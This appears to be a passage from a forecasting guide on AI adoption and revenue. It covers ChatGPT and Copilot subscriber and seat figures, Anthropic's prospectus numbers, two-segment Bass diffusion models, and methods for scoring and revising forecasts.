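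The Fortune article covered a Deutsche Bank analysis of payments in five European countries, which suggested that subscriptions there had stopped growing. That pause was a poor guide to the worldwide total, though Europe may have differed from other regions. Four months later, OpenAI said that January and February were on track to be its best months ever for new subscribers, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months*. A forecaster who had taken the pause to mean that nearly everyone willing to pay was already paying would probably have underestimated new subscriptions.

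Prices complicate the revenue forecast further. Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* describes an internal OpenAI forecast for the end of 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI forecasts $8 ChatGPT Go tier will drive consumer subscribers to 122M* (2026), subscribers to the $8 Go plan would rise about 36-fold to 112 million, while subscribers to the $20 Plus plan would fall 80% to about 9 million.

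The forecast implies that OpenAI started with about 45 million Plus subscribers and 3 million Go subscribers, who would pay about $925 million a month at those prices. The forecast numbers would bring in about $1,076 million a month, so subscription revenue would rise by only 16% while the number of subscribers grew to about two and a half times its starting level. Go also carries advertising, so a full calculation would have to include advertising revenue per user.

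Sacra's *Flat ChatGPT Pricing Caps Revenue* points out that ChatGPT subscribers often pay the same $20 however much they use it. For this kind of consumer product, heavier use raises revenue mainly by making people more likely to stay or upgrade.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft sells Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, to organisations that use its office software, at a list price of $30 per user per month. Microsoft first published a seat count in January 2026. Foley (2026) noted that the count left out consumer subscriptions and the much larger number of employees using the free Copilot Chat.

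| Date | Paid seats | Share of about 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | 20 million | 4.4% |
| July 2026 | Over 30 million | About 7% |

Multiplying seats by the list price overstates revenue. At the list price, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm, reports that many customers get discounts of 20 to 40%. If every customer did, revenue would be $6.5 to $8.6 billion.

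Microsoft's E7 package bundles Copilot with security software and tools for managing AI agents. Microsoft (2026) reports that customers bought millions of E7 seats in the package's first two months. If Microsoft counts these as Copilot seats, they could make up a good part of the ten million added between April and July. Some buyers may have mainly wanted the security software, so a forecaster should assume lower use for bundled seats than for seats that customers chose separately.

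Many seats may also go unused. *Azure Tops $100B, Copilot Paid Seats Jump to 30M* gives a second-hand account, credited to the news site The Decoder, of a leaked Microsoft memo from before the July count. In the memo, only 20 to 30% of paying users used Copilot each week, which would be 4 to 6 million people out of about 20 million seats.

In July, Microsoft told investors that new deployments were reaching "high usage" within days instead of months. It defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month. This doesn't necessarily contradict the memo, because a worker who opens Copilot once counts as active for the whole month, and new customers may use it more than older ones.

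A forecaster in July could have projected 35 million seats for October if sales fell back to 5 million a quarter, or 40 million if they stayed at 10 million. Neither forecast can be scored, because Microsoft gave no new user numbers in October (Millward, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, 2026). Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) instead reports that daily users rose by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year.

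Those rates don't give a count of users without a starting number. Microsoft had also just merged its consumer and business versions of Copilot, so the daily figure may include consumers. The missing seat count is mild evidence that growth disappointed, especially since Microsoft admitted weaker sales of some other office products. But Microsoft is moving towards metered charges, which makes seats a less complete measure of its business.

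The number of Copilot customers paying metered charges grew by over 75% in the quarter to September. From 1 December, metered billing is on by default, with an adjustable spending limit, for Copilot licences aimed at businesses with up to 300 seats. That default will cause a jump in the number of customers with metered billing switched on, so a forecast should count customers that incur charges instead.

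### What net revenue retention leaves out

Vendors that charge by use often publish their net revenue retention, which is this year's revenue from last year's customers divided by what those same customers paid last year. A simple forecast of next year's revenue is this year's revenue multiplied by net revenue retention, plus what new customers are expected to pay.

Net revenue retention excludes new customers, so it can be high at a company that has stopped attracting any. Suppose a vendor has 100 customers that pay $10,000 each. Ninety leave, the other ten raise their spending to $200,000 each, and nobody new joins. Net revenue retention is 200% because revenue has doubled, but the vendor has lost 90% of its customers and now depends on ten.

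### Anthropic's prospectus

A forecaster can learn a lot from figures like those in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares. First-half revenue was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). An early figure for third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and the amended prospectus of 2 November gave $16.96 billion. The table gives the quarterly history, some of it calculated by subtraction from totals for longer periods.

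| Quarter | Revenue | Growth from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September. We can use this figure to roughly separate revenue from new and existing customers. Revenue was about $2.7 billion in the year to September 2025 and $35.3 billion in the following year. If the earlier year's customers paid nine times as much in the second year, they accounted for $24.7 billion of that year's revenue. Newer customers paid the other $10.6 billion, or 30%.

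If Anthropic instead compares the third quarter of each year, the share from new customers is 27%. Both results assume that the measure covers all customers, including individual subscribers. On these assumptions, new customers alone paid nearly four times the company's total revenue a year earlier, so there is no shortage of new business behind the net revenue retention figure.

The 900% may still overstate how much existing customers expanded. If the comparison is between full years, a customer that joined in September 2025 has only one month of spending in the first year and twelve in the second, so its spending appears to rise twelvefold even if its monthly bill never changes. If all customers had kept spending at their rate in the third quarter of 2025, they would have paid about twice as much in the second year as in the first. The remaining growth would be about four and a half times,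 which is still very high.

In June, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) had estimated a far lower net revenue retention for Anthropic, between 140% and 170%. Such rates may be realistic for software priced per user, but a customer that pays for AI by usage can multiply its spending without adding users.

The prospectus also groups customers by how much they spent in the year to September 2026. Sacra gives the revenue.

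| Spending in the past year | Customers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Over $10 million | About 250 | |
| $1 million to $10 million | About 1,650 | |
| $100,000 to $1 million | About 10,000 | |
| All customers over $100,000 | Over 11,900 | $26.1 billion (74%) |
| Under $100,000 | About 40 million | About $9.2 billion (26%) |

The larger customers paid an average of $2.2 million each, and the smaller ones about $230, close to the price of a year on the $20 monthly plan. Grouping customers by spending doesn't show how many are new. Anthropic (2026) reported over 500 customers spending at a rate of more than $1 million a year in February, and over 1,900 had spent that much by September, but many could be old customers whose spending grew. The 300,000 customers in Anthropic (2025) are only businesses, so the difference between that figure and the 40 million a year later doesn't measure growth.

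The way customers pay gives a rough upper limit on consumers' share of revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of revenue came from metered use and 21% from subscriptions, which include individual and business plans. Consumers therefore probably provided less than 21%, unless individuals also spent heavily on metered use. A guess of 10 to 15% seems more reasonable, given how many companies buy subscriptions. Before the filing, PitchBook estimated that businesses provided 80% of revenue, but the 20% this would leave for consumers looks too high.

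Little of Anthropic's future revenue is under contract. Customers had committed to $13.8 billion that Anthropic had yet to earn, less than one quarter's revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) notes that more than 80% of current revenue came from models no more than six months old. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether the next few models are good, which a retention curve from older models can't show. The 80% includes revenue from existing customers who moved to newer models, so it isn't the share of customers who are new.

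Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of 5% each. Losing one would hardly change the number of customers but would noticeably reduce revenue. For customers this large, a forecaster should estimate each one's chance of leaving instead of applying an average cancellation rate.

Several things could explain Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%, so they explain only a small part of the fall from 144%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed stronger competing models and possibly the time of year, and expected growth to pick up. Growth did pick up after the previous slow quarter, at the end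 of 2025.

Companies might also be tiring of the cost of AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a Bain survey in which many firms were disappointed by their savings from AI. But that was in June, and Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half in the next quarter.

With so little history, forecasts of next year's revenue vary widely. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) got about $82 billion by extrapolating the slowdown in growth, and at least $193 billion from every growth rate it measured in the filing. If net revenue retention stayed at 900% for another year, existing customers alone would bring in $318 billion. Anthropic warned that it did not expect growth to continue at comparable rates (IANS, *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*, 2026).

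The low forecast of $82 billion looks too low. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October, so growth would almost have to stop for that forecast to be right. But a busy month can inflate annualised revenue. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of metered sales by 13 and monthly subscriptions by 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by Willison (2026).

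### Multiplying optimistic guesses

Small errors in a component model compound quickly when they all point the same way. If each of the language tutor's five inputs is 20% too high, the revenue forecast will be about two and a half times what it should be. This can easily happen when the same enthusiastic team makes every guess, and no single guess will look unreasonable.

Multiplying all the low guesses together, and then all the high ones, gives a range of $25,000 to $3.4 million a month. That is too wide if the errors are independent, because some will cancel out. Independent ranges can be combined by first writing each one as a factor above and below its central guess, such as 2 for a range of 10 to 40% around 20%. Squaring the natural logs of these factors, adding the squares and taking the square root gives the log of the combined factor. Here the combined factor is 3.5, so the 80%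 range for monthly revenue is about $82,000 to $1 million.

Errors are rarely independent. Fewer people would try a disappointing tutor, and fewer of those would keep using it or pay for it, which makes the true range wider. Other errors partly cancel out, since a bigger advertising campaign reaches more people but probably less interested ones. A forecaster can allow for this by working through a few complete scenarios, such as a weak product or a price war, and changing all the affected inputs together.

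Forecasters can also compare the result with an existing product. Microsoft had sold Copilot for only about 7% of its commercial seats by July 2026, though it already had contracts with those customers. A start-up whose model implies seats for 20% of all eligible workers within two years needs a good reason to expect about three times that share.

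## Allow for the effect of each segment on the other

Many people belong to both the consumer and business segments, which separate forecasts don't account for. An employee who likes a chatbot at home may start using it for work, and one who learns it at work may start using it at home. Adoption in one segment can therefore make adoption in the other start earlier or spread faster, but it can also take paying customers from the other segment.

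### How AI use moves between home and work

The first effect is that people can bring AI tools they use at home into their work. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, surveyed nearly 10,000 employees in Germany in the second half of 2024. Of these, 64% used AI tools at work at least occasionally, but only about a third of those users said their employer had introduced the tool they relied on most. Surveys of German firms typically find adoption rates of 10 to 27%.

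The 64% is high partly because the survey counted even rare use of any one of several kinds of tool, including voice assistants and collaborative robots. Only 23% of users who had started using AI themselves used it often or always, compared with 45% of those whose employer had introduced the main tool. Employee-led use may therefore help a forecaster judge when firms will start buying, but it is less useful for predicting how much they will use what they buy.

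Employers may allow AI tools that they didn't introduce, and recent surveys of unapproved use differ widely in what they count. In a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees, between a fifth and a third used AI outside their IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. All the respondents worked for organisations with at least 1,000 staff, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) puts the share of workers who use unapproved tools every month at half. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 76% of 1,020 employees polled in May 2026 had worked with AI tools that they found themselves.

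Many people in that last poll may have broken no rule, since 41% said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance. But some workers may not admit to using AI. Woollacott (2026), in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work*, reports that many hide it because they worry managers will think AI can do their jobs. A forecaster can't average these percentages, and none of them shows how many employers later buy the tool their staff were using.

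Using an AI product at work can also lead people to use it at home. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise Gives AI Models a Path to Consumer Loyalty* reports that 78% of employees whose organisation provides an AI platform also use that platform outside work. PYMNTS infers that employers influence which AI products consumers choose. But some of these employees were probably using the product at home first, and employers may buy whatever is already popular. To measure the effect, a survey would have to ask people whether they first used the product at home or at work, or follow them before and after their employer bought a licence.

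Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) has the same limitation. In its March survey of 2,021 US adults, 76% of employed AI users with an employer-paid subscription used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The figure was 58% for people who paid for their own subscription and 38% for those on free versions. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether employers or workers drive the difference. The 58% figure means a good deal of "consumer" subscription revenue comes from people doing their jobs. If their employers start paying, that revenue will move to the business segment without anyone using AI more.

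A third link exists when one company sells both versions. An improvement to Microsoft's merged Copilot app, which Foley describes in *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'* (2026), reaches both segments on the same day. Their growth will then rise and fall together even if neither segment influences the other.

Finally, work use can displace personal use. Suppose 10,000 employees get company licences at $20 each a month, and 5% of them had been paying $20 a month for their own. The vendor loses at most $10,000 a month in consumer subscriptions and gains $200,000 from the company. If the company chose a rival's product, the vendor could lose the $10,000 and gain nothing.

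### A correlation across Europe

Workers and firms in Europe tend to use AI in the same industries and countries. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) draws on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. Overall, 12% used generative AI at work, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Henseke compared these answers with Eurostat's survey of firms across 303 combinations of industry and country, and found a correlation of 0.86 between AI use by workers and by firms.

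A correlation of 0.86 means that either measure accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the other (0.86² = 0.74). It can't show whether workers persuaded firms, firms equipped workers, or both responded to something else. An industry full of office jobs will have many workers and many firms using AI, whichever started first. Henseke used the comparison only to check that the workers' answers were believable, and the data cover a single year.

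A better test would compare industries with similar jobs to see whether those where workers used AI more in 2024 had larger increases in firm adoption in 2025. Even then, researchers would have to rule out differences in management as the cause. Henseke notes that Bick and colleagues found employer encouragement to be the main explanation for the gap between Europe and the US. In Henseke's own results, workers' skills, the content of their jobs and their say in workplace decisions matter more.

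### A Bass model for two segments

The Bass model can include these effects with one extra term for each segment. Bakshi, Hosanagar and Van den Bulte (2007), in *New Product Diffusion with Two Interacting Segments or Products*, analyse a model of this kind. Written in shares rather than numbers of users, it is:

dC/dt = (pC + qC × C + kC × B)(1 − C)

dB/dt = (pB + qB × B + kB × C)(1 − B)

- C and B are the shares of eventual consumer and business adopters who have adopted by time t.
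- pC, qC, pB and qB are the ordinary Bass values of p and q for each segment.
- kC is the influence of business adopters on consumers, and kB is the influence of consumers on businesses. Either can be positive, negative or zero.

When both k terms are zero, these are two separate Bass models. When both are nonzero, no formula gives adoption at a later date, so the forecaster calculates it one period at a time.

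Suppose a vendor launches a business version of a chatbot when 30% of its eventual consumers already use it. For consumers, pC is 0.03, qC is 0.4 and kC is zero. For businesses, pB is 0.01, qB is 0.5 and kB is 0.1. In the first year, the share of eventual business customers who buy is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 4%. Without the effect of consumers, it would be 1%. By the second year, 40.5% of eventual consumers use the chatbot, so the share of eventual business customers who buy that year is (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.405) × 0.96, or 6.8%.

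| Years since business launch | Consumers | Businesses, kB = 0 | Businesses, kB = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 41% | 1% | 4% |
| 2 | 52% | 2% | 11% |
| 3 | 63% | 5% | 21% |
| 4 | 74% | 8% | 35% |
| 5 | 82% | 12% | 52% |

Businesses pass 10% in the second year instead of the fifth, and reach half their ceiling in the fifth year instead of the ninth. The ceiling doesn't change.

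A forecaster who ignored consumers could still fit a single Bass curve closely to the first three years of business sales, with p at about 0.04 and q at about 0.70. The curve would forecast 74% adoption for the sixth year, not far from the two-segment model's 69%. But in a country where the vendor has no consumer users, the same values would forecast 21% adoption after three years, when the true figure would be 5%.

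Negative influence can have more dramatic effects. In one of Bakshi and colleagues' examples, each segment has 100 potential users. Users in the first segment attract people in the second, but users in the second put off people in the first. If both start with no users, the first segment gains about 14 and then loses them all. If the vendor gives free samples to ten people in the first segment at launch, everyone in both eventually adopts.

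Bakshi and colleagues were thinking of status brands such as Porsche, whose sports car drivers disliked seeing the company's SUVs on school runs. People seem unlikely to give up a chatbot at home because offices use it. A negative k is more plausible in a forecast of paid personal subscriptions than in a forecast of home use.

### Why sales can fall between two segments

A vendor's total sales can fall temporarily if one segment has nearly finished buying before the other starts buying in volume. Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2002), in *Riding the Saddle*, looked for such dips, which they called saddles, in US consumer electronics. In a third to a half of cases, sales peaked, fell for longer than chance would explain, and later exceeded the first peak.

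Their explanation is that early buyers and mainstream buyers form separate markets that don't communicate much with each other. In their simulations of individual buyers, a saddle appeared more than half the time when communication between the markets was weak, but less than 5% of the time when it was almost as strong as communication within each market.

*Blazing Saddles*, a later paper by Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues (2006), put this into equations like those above, in which early buyers influence mainstream ones but not the reverse. It fitted the equations to seven products, including PCs and video recorders. Early buyers' influence on mainstream buyers averaged 0.10, compared with 0.62 for influence among early buyers and 0.48 among mainstream buyers, and it was the weakest of the three for every product.

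When calculated in yearly steps with typical values from that paper, sales reach about 16.6 million units in the seventh year, fall to 14.3 million by the ninth, and pass their earlier peak in the eleventh. Raising the influence between markets from 0.07 to 0.5 removes the dip. Van den Bulte and Joshi, in *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators*, also found that one-way influence can produce a dip.

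Saddles have other causes too. Chandrasekaran and Tellis, in *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, studied 10 products in 19 countries and found 148 saddles, with an average fall of 29%. Gaps between groups of buyers helped explain the saddles for information and entertainment products, but recessions better explained those for kitchen and laundry products. New technology played a part in both, probably because buyers wait when they expect something better soon, as AI buyers have plenty of reason to do.

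The division between early and mainstream buyers also differs from the division between consumers and businesses. Mobile phones, the one product of the seven without a clear saddle, had business and personal users in both the early and the mainstream markets. Still, a saddle can occur within the business segment. Goldenberg and colleagues interviewed 30 managers at Israeli technology firms, mostly people they already knew, and 22 had seen a saddle in at least one new product. Some blamed early sales that were really trials, such as purchases by research groups trying out a new technology. An AI vendor that sells mainly to companies' innovation teams could see the same fall in sales when it runs out of such teams.

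The fall is in new purchases per year, not in the total number of adopters. For a subscription product, a saddle would look like a period of slower user growth, which a forecaster could easily mistake for a sign that adoption had reached its ceiling.

### When to model the segments together

A joint model of the two segments is appropriate if (1) the other segment plausibly affects the one being forecast, (2) the other segment's adoption will change a lot before the forecast date or differs from its level in the data used to estimate the growth rates, and (3) the effect is big enough to change a decision. Forecasters can check the third condition by running the forecast once with k at zero and once with k at its highest reasonable value. If both results lead to the same decision, separate models with a slightly wider range are enough.

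By this rule, forecasts for a new business version of a popular chatbot, or for a launch in a country with far fewer consumer users, need a joint model. A one-year forecast of the share of US firms using AI probably doesn't need one. The recent growth rate already includes consumers' influence on those firms, and consumer use is unlikely to change enough in a year to alter that rate much.

It's best not to estimate k from two short adoption series, because both will be rising and almost any statistical model will find a connection. A new AI model can also speed up both at once. A vendor can instead ask new business customers whether their staff already used the product and whether that prompted the purchase. If 7% of the remaining firms buy in a year when consumer adoption averages 40% of its ceiling, and half of those buyers say staff use prompted the purchase, then kB is about 0.035 / 0.4,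 or 0.09. Buyers may not know the real reason, so the forecaster should also try half and double that value.

### Count each person once

The Real-Time Population Survey shows how much the two groups of users overlapped in the second quarter of 2026. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) report that 54.8% of US adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI outside work. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) reports that 45.2% of employed adults used it for their jobs. These add up to 100%, but *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) reports that only 61.8% used it for any purpose.

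The sum is wrong because the work figure is a share of employed people, not of all adults, and because most people who use AI at work also use it at home. If about three quarters of these adults have jobs, work users are about 34% of the whole group. Each adult then fits into one of four categories, using AI only at work, only at home, in both places or in neither.

| Category | Share of adults aged 18 to 64 |
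|---|---|
| Use AI outside work only | 28% |
| Use AI both at work and outside it | 27% |
| Use AI for work only | 7% |
| Don't use AI | 38% |

On these figures, about four in five people who use AI for work also use it outside work. So PYMNTS's 78% isn't evidence that employees with a company tool are unusually likely to use AI at home. If employers influence home use, they may mostly affect which product people use.

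The survey also shows little sign that work use is replacing personal use. The share who use AI only for work fell from 8.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 7.0%, while use for work rose from 33% to 45% of employed adults. But the questions don't cover payment, so someone who cancelled a personal subscription and kept using the free version would give the same answers as before.

For a single product, a forecaster can assign each account to the segment of whoever chose or paid for it, and record separately whether people use it for work. An employee with both a company licence and a personal subscription counts once in a forecast of users, but both payments count in a forecast of revenue. If the vendor publishes only a combined total, as it may for a merged app, the forecaster should forecast that total and estimate the split from a survey that asks the same people about both work and personal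 use.

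## State probabilities, score them and revise

A growth curve, a reference class and a component model usually give different answers to the same question, so the forecaster should combine them into a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each range of outcomes. For most purposes, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are enough. The outcome should fall below the 10th percentile one time in ten, below the 50th half the time, and above the 90th one time in ten.

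### From several methods to one range

One business question is what share of US firms will report using AI in the six Census surveys from April to June 2027. The six surveys up to 1 November 2026 averaged 24.1%. The simplest forecast is that the share will stay at that level. Two others extend past growth, one by adding the same number of percentage points each year and the other by keeping the logit slope constant.

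A forecaster can weight these methods by how accurate each would have been in the past. The table shows what each method would have forecast for early October 2026 from the Census figures for November 2025 and April 2026. The actual share was 24.6%. Each weight is one divided by the method's squared error, scaled so that the weights add up to 100%.

| Method | Test forecast for October 2026 | Error, in points | Weight | Forecast for spring 2027 |
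|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 19.8% | 4.8 | 7% | 24.1% |
| Same points per year | 22.5% | 2.1 | 39% | 29.5% |
| Constant logit slope | 22.8% | 1.8 | 54% | 30.6% |

The weighted average is 29.7%. A single test can't establish that a constant logit slope is better than a straight line, but equal weights on those two methods give about 30%, so the choice of weights hardly matters here.

Weights that suit one series may not suit another. *The Year AI Went Industrial* reports that the share of businesses paying for AI in Ramp's data rose from 5% in 2023 to 44% in 2025. Depending on the exact months, extending a straight line through those figures gives a forecast of 60 to 63% for October 2026, while assuming a constant logit slope with a ceiling of 100% gives 70 to 75%. The actual figure was 56.8%, so the constant slope did at least as badly as assuming the share would stay at 44%.

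Adding more forecasts to an average doesn't always improve it, so it's better to drop a method with a bad record than to include it for balance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared professional forecasters with AI forecasting bots on the platform Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 below.

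The next step is to add scenarios for large or rare events that could break the trend, such as an accounting software company turning on an AI assistant for all its customers, or a new model that is useful to trades that have had no use for AI. Ordinary price cuts and model releases don't need their own scenarios, because they are already part of the trend. OpenAI made one such cut at the end of July 2026, when it lowered the price of its Luna model by 80%, according to BNN Bloomberg.

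The consumer forecast is for the share of US adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI outside work, as measured in the first Real-Time Population Survey round from May 2027 onward. The share was about 50% in November 2025. Extending the previous year's growth by either method would have given 55.2% for the second quarter of 2026, and the actual figure was 54.8%. Both methods now forecast about 65%.

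| Scenario | Firms: probability | Firms: central forecast | Consumers: probability | Consumers: central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 70% | 29.7% | 65% | 65% |
| Growth speeds up | 15% | 33% | 10% | 70% |
| Growth slows | 15% | 26% | 25% | 60% |

The probabilities are judgements. A slowdown gets more weight for consumers than for firms because many of the people who still don't use AI at home probably never will. Within each scenario, outcomes follow a bell curve. Its standard deviation is 2 points for firms, about the size of the growth methods' errors in the test, and 2.5 points for consumers.

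To combine the scenarios, a forecaster averages the chance of falling below a given outcome in each one, weighted by the scenario probabilities. For firms, the chance of falling below 26% is about 3% if growth continues, 50% if it slows and almost zero if it speeds up. The weighted average is 0.7 × 3% + 0.15 × 50%, or about 10%, so 26% is the 10th percentile.

| Forecast | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile | Chance of reaching the threshold |
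|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI, April to June 2027 | 26.0% | 29.7% | 33.2% | 45% (threshold 30%) |
| US adults using AI outside work, May 2027 | 59.2% | 64.4% | 69.0% | 43% (threshold 65%) |

The forecaster should check how much the judgements affect the forecast. Raising the probability of faster business growth from 15% to 30%, and lowering that of the first scenario by the same amount, raises the median by only half a point. But it raises the chance of reaching the 30% threshold from 45% to 53%, because the threshold is close to the median.

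### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a yes-or-no forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 45% forecast scores (0.45 − 1)² = 0.30 if the event happens and 0.45² = 0.20 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

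Brier scores are only comparable between forecasters who answered the same questions, and a few questions can decide the ranking. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts by the company's superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, with prices on the prediction market Polymarket. Over 16 races, the superforecasters' average score was 0.086 and the market's was 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%, for scores of 0.23 and 0.32. This race accounts for about two fifths of the gap between the averages.

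The quantile score, also called pinball loss, does the same for a range. The score for each percentile is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, multiplied by a weight. If the outcome is higher than the forecast, the weight is the percentile as a fraction, such as 0.9 for the 90th. If it is lower, the weight is one minus that fraction. The quantile score is the average across percentiles, and lower is better. A narrow range helps lower the score, but an outcome far outside the range raises it a lot.

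A single-number forecast can be scored the same way by using that number for all three percentiles, which makes the score half the error. The table compares the forecast for US firms with two baselines.

| Outcome | Forecast of 26.0%, 29.7% and 33.2% | No change (24.1%) | Constant logit slope (30.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.69 | 1.45 | 1.80 |
| 31% | 0.46 | 3.45 | 0.20 |
| 35% | 1.72 | 5.45 | 2.20 |

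A baseline can win on one question by luck, as the constant slope would if the outcome were 31%. A forecaster who can't beat both baselines over a dozen or more questions adds nothing to them. For revenue and other quantities that can double in a year, it's better to score the natural logs, so that a forecast of half the outcome scores as badly as a forecast of double.

### ChatGPT's missed target

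OpenAI hoped to have a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 and reached that number about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, citing the same report by The Information, describes that figure as an OpenAI projection.

A target is a level that a company wants to reach, and its managers may set it high to push staff or low to be sure of passing it. A forecast is a level that somebody thinks likely, preferably with a probability attached. OpenAI gave no probability for its target of a billion, so nobody can give it a Brier score, but outsiders could have forecast whether the company would reach it.

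ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million on 6 October. To reach OpenAI's target of a billion by the end of the year, it needed to add about 70 million a month. It had recently been adding 48 million a month, which would have brought it to about 940 million. If it had kept doubling every eight months, it would have just passed a billion. A forecaster might reasonably have given the target a 30% chance on 6 October, and would have received a Brier score of 0.09 when OpenAI missed it.

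Growth slowed that autumn. PYMNTS mentions stronger competition and a user backlash against GPT-5. Interpolating between the October and February announcements puts ChatGPT at about 860 million users at the end of 2025, 14% short of the target.

On 31 July 2026, OpenAI announced more than a billion "active users" across all its products, not only ChatGPT. By then the delay looked to some like the start of a plateau. The Next Web called it the first real sign that OpenAI was struggling to meet its own forecasts, and said growth was far harder to sustain at a billion users than at a hundred million.

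A forecaster who agreed that growth had slowed would have extended the pace since late February, about 20 million new users a month, and predicted 1.04 billion users by late September. On 29 September, 60 days after the July announcement, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion. The forecast would have been 13% too low and would have missed about four fifths of the growth since July. A range based on past growth would also have been too low, because even 48 million new users a month leads to only 1.1 billion.

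The timing of the jump is uncertain. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Adam Fry gave the same figure on 2 November and said ChatGPT had added 200 million users in two months. Counting back from that date would put the start of the growth in early September, but ПРАЙМ had already reported 1.2 billion in September, so Fry was more likely describing August and September. DoNews reports that OpenAI was still saying "more than 1.2 billion" in early December.

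Anyone who revised the forecast in October to assume another 100 million users a month would have expected about 1.4 billion by December. That is probably too high by about as much as the slowdown forecast was too low. A better July forecast would have kept the median near 1.05 billion but included perhaps a 10 to 15% chance of a jump.

### How earlier forecasts did

The clearest forecasting record is for revenue, which combines sales to consumers and businesses. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people made forecasts about AI in 2025. One question was about the combined annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a median forecast of $16 billion and an outcome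 of $30.4 billion.

The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's August 2024 revenue, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, while the actual result was about 4.8 times the year-end total. Applying the forecasters' growth rate to the year-end total gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly half of the error on a log scale. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, forecast $17 billion. She concluded on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had probably just multiplied the starting figure by a factor that seemed suitable.

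A simple baseline that assumed 2024's growth rate would continue would have done better. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024, to $6.5 billion (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*), and the same growth in 2025 gives about $20 billion.

Metaculus ran the same question with far fewer people. In an early snapshot of Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), seven forecasters had a median of $15.7 billion, and the middle half of their distribution ran from $8.7 billion to $29.8 billion. In a version that closed in February 2025, nine forecasters had a better median, $18.2 billion, but a narrower range, from $13.8 billion to $26.2 billion. The two groups' quantile scores, using the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, were almost the same, at 4.4 and 4.5, because the February group's overconfidence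 offset its better median. Both groups beat the constant-growth baseline, which scores 5.1 as a single-number forecast.

A later Metaculus estimate, from 13 forecasters, was $29.9 billion, within 2% of the outcome. If they made it near the end of the year, when most of the revenue reports were out, its accuracy shows the value of updating more than skill at long-range forecasting.

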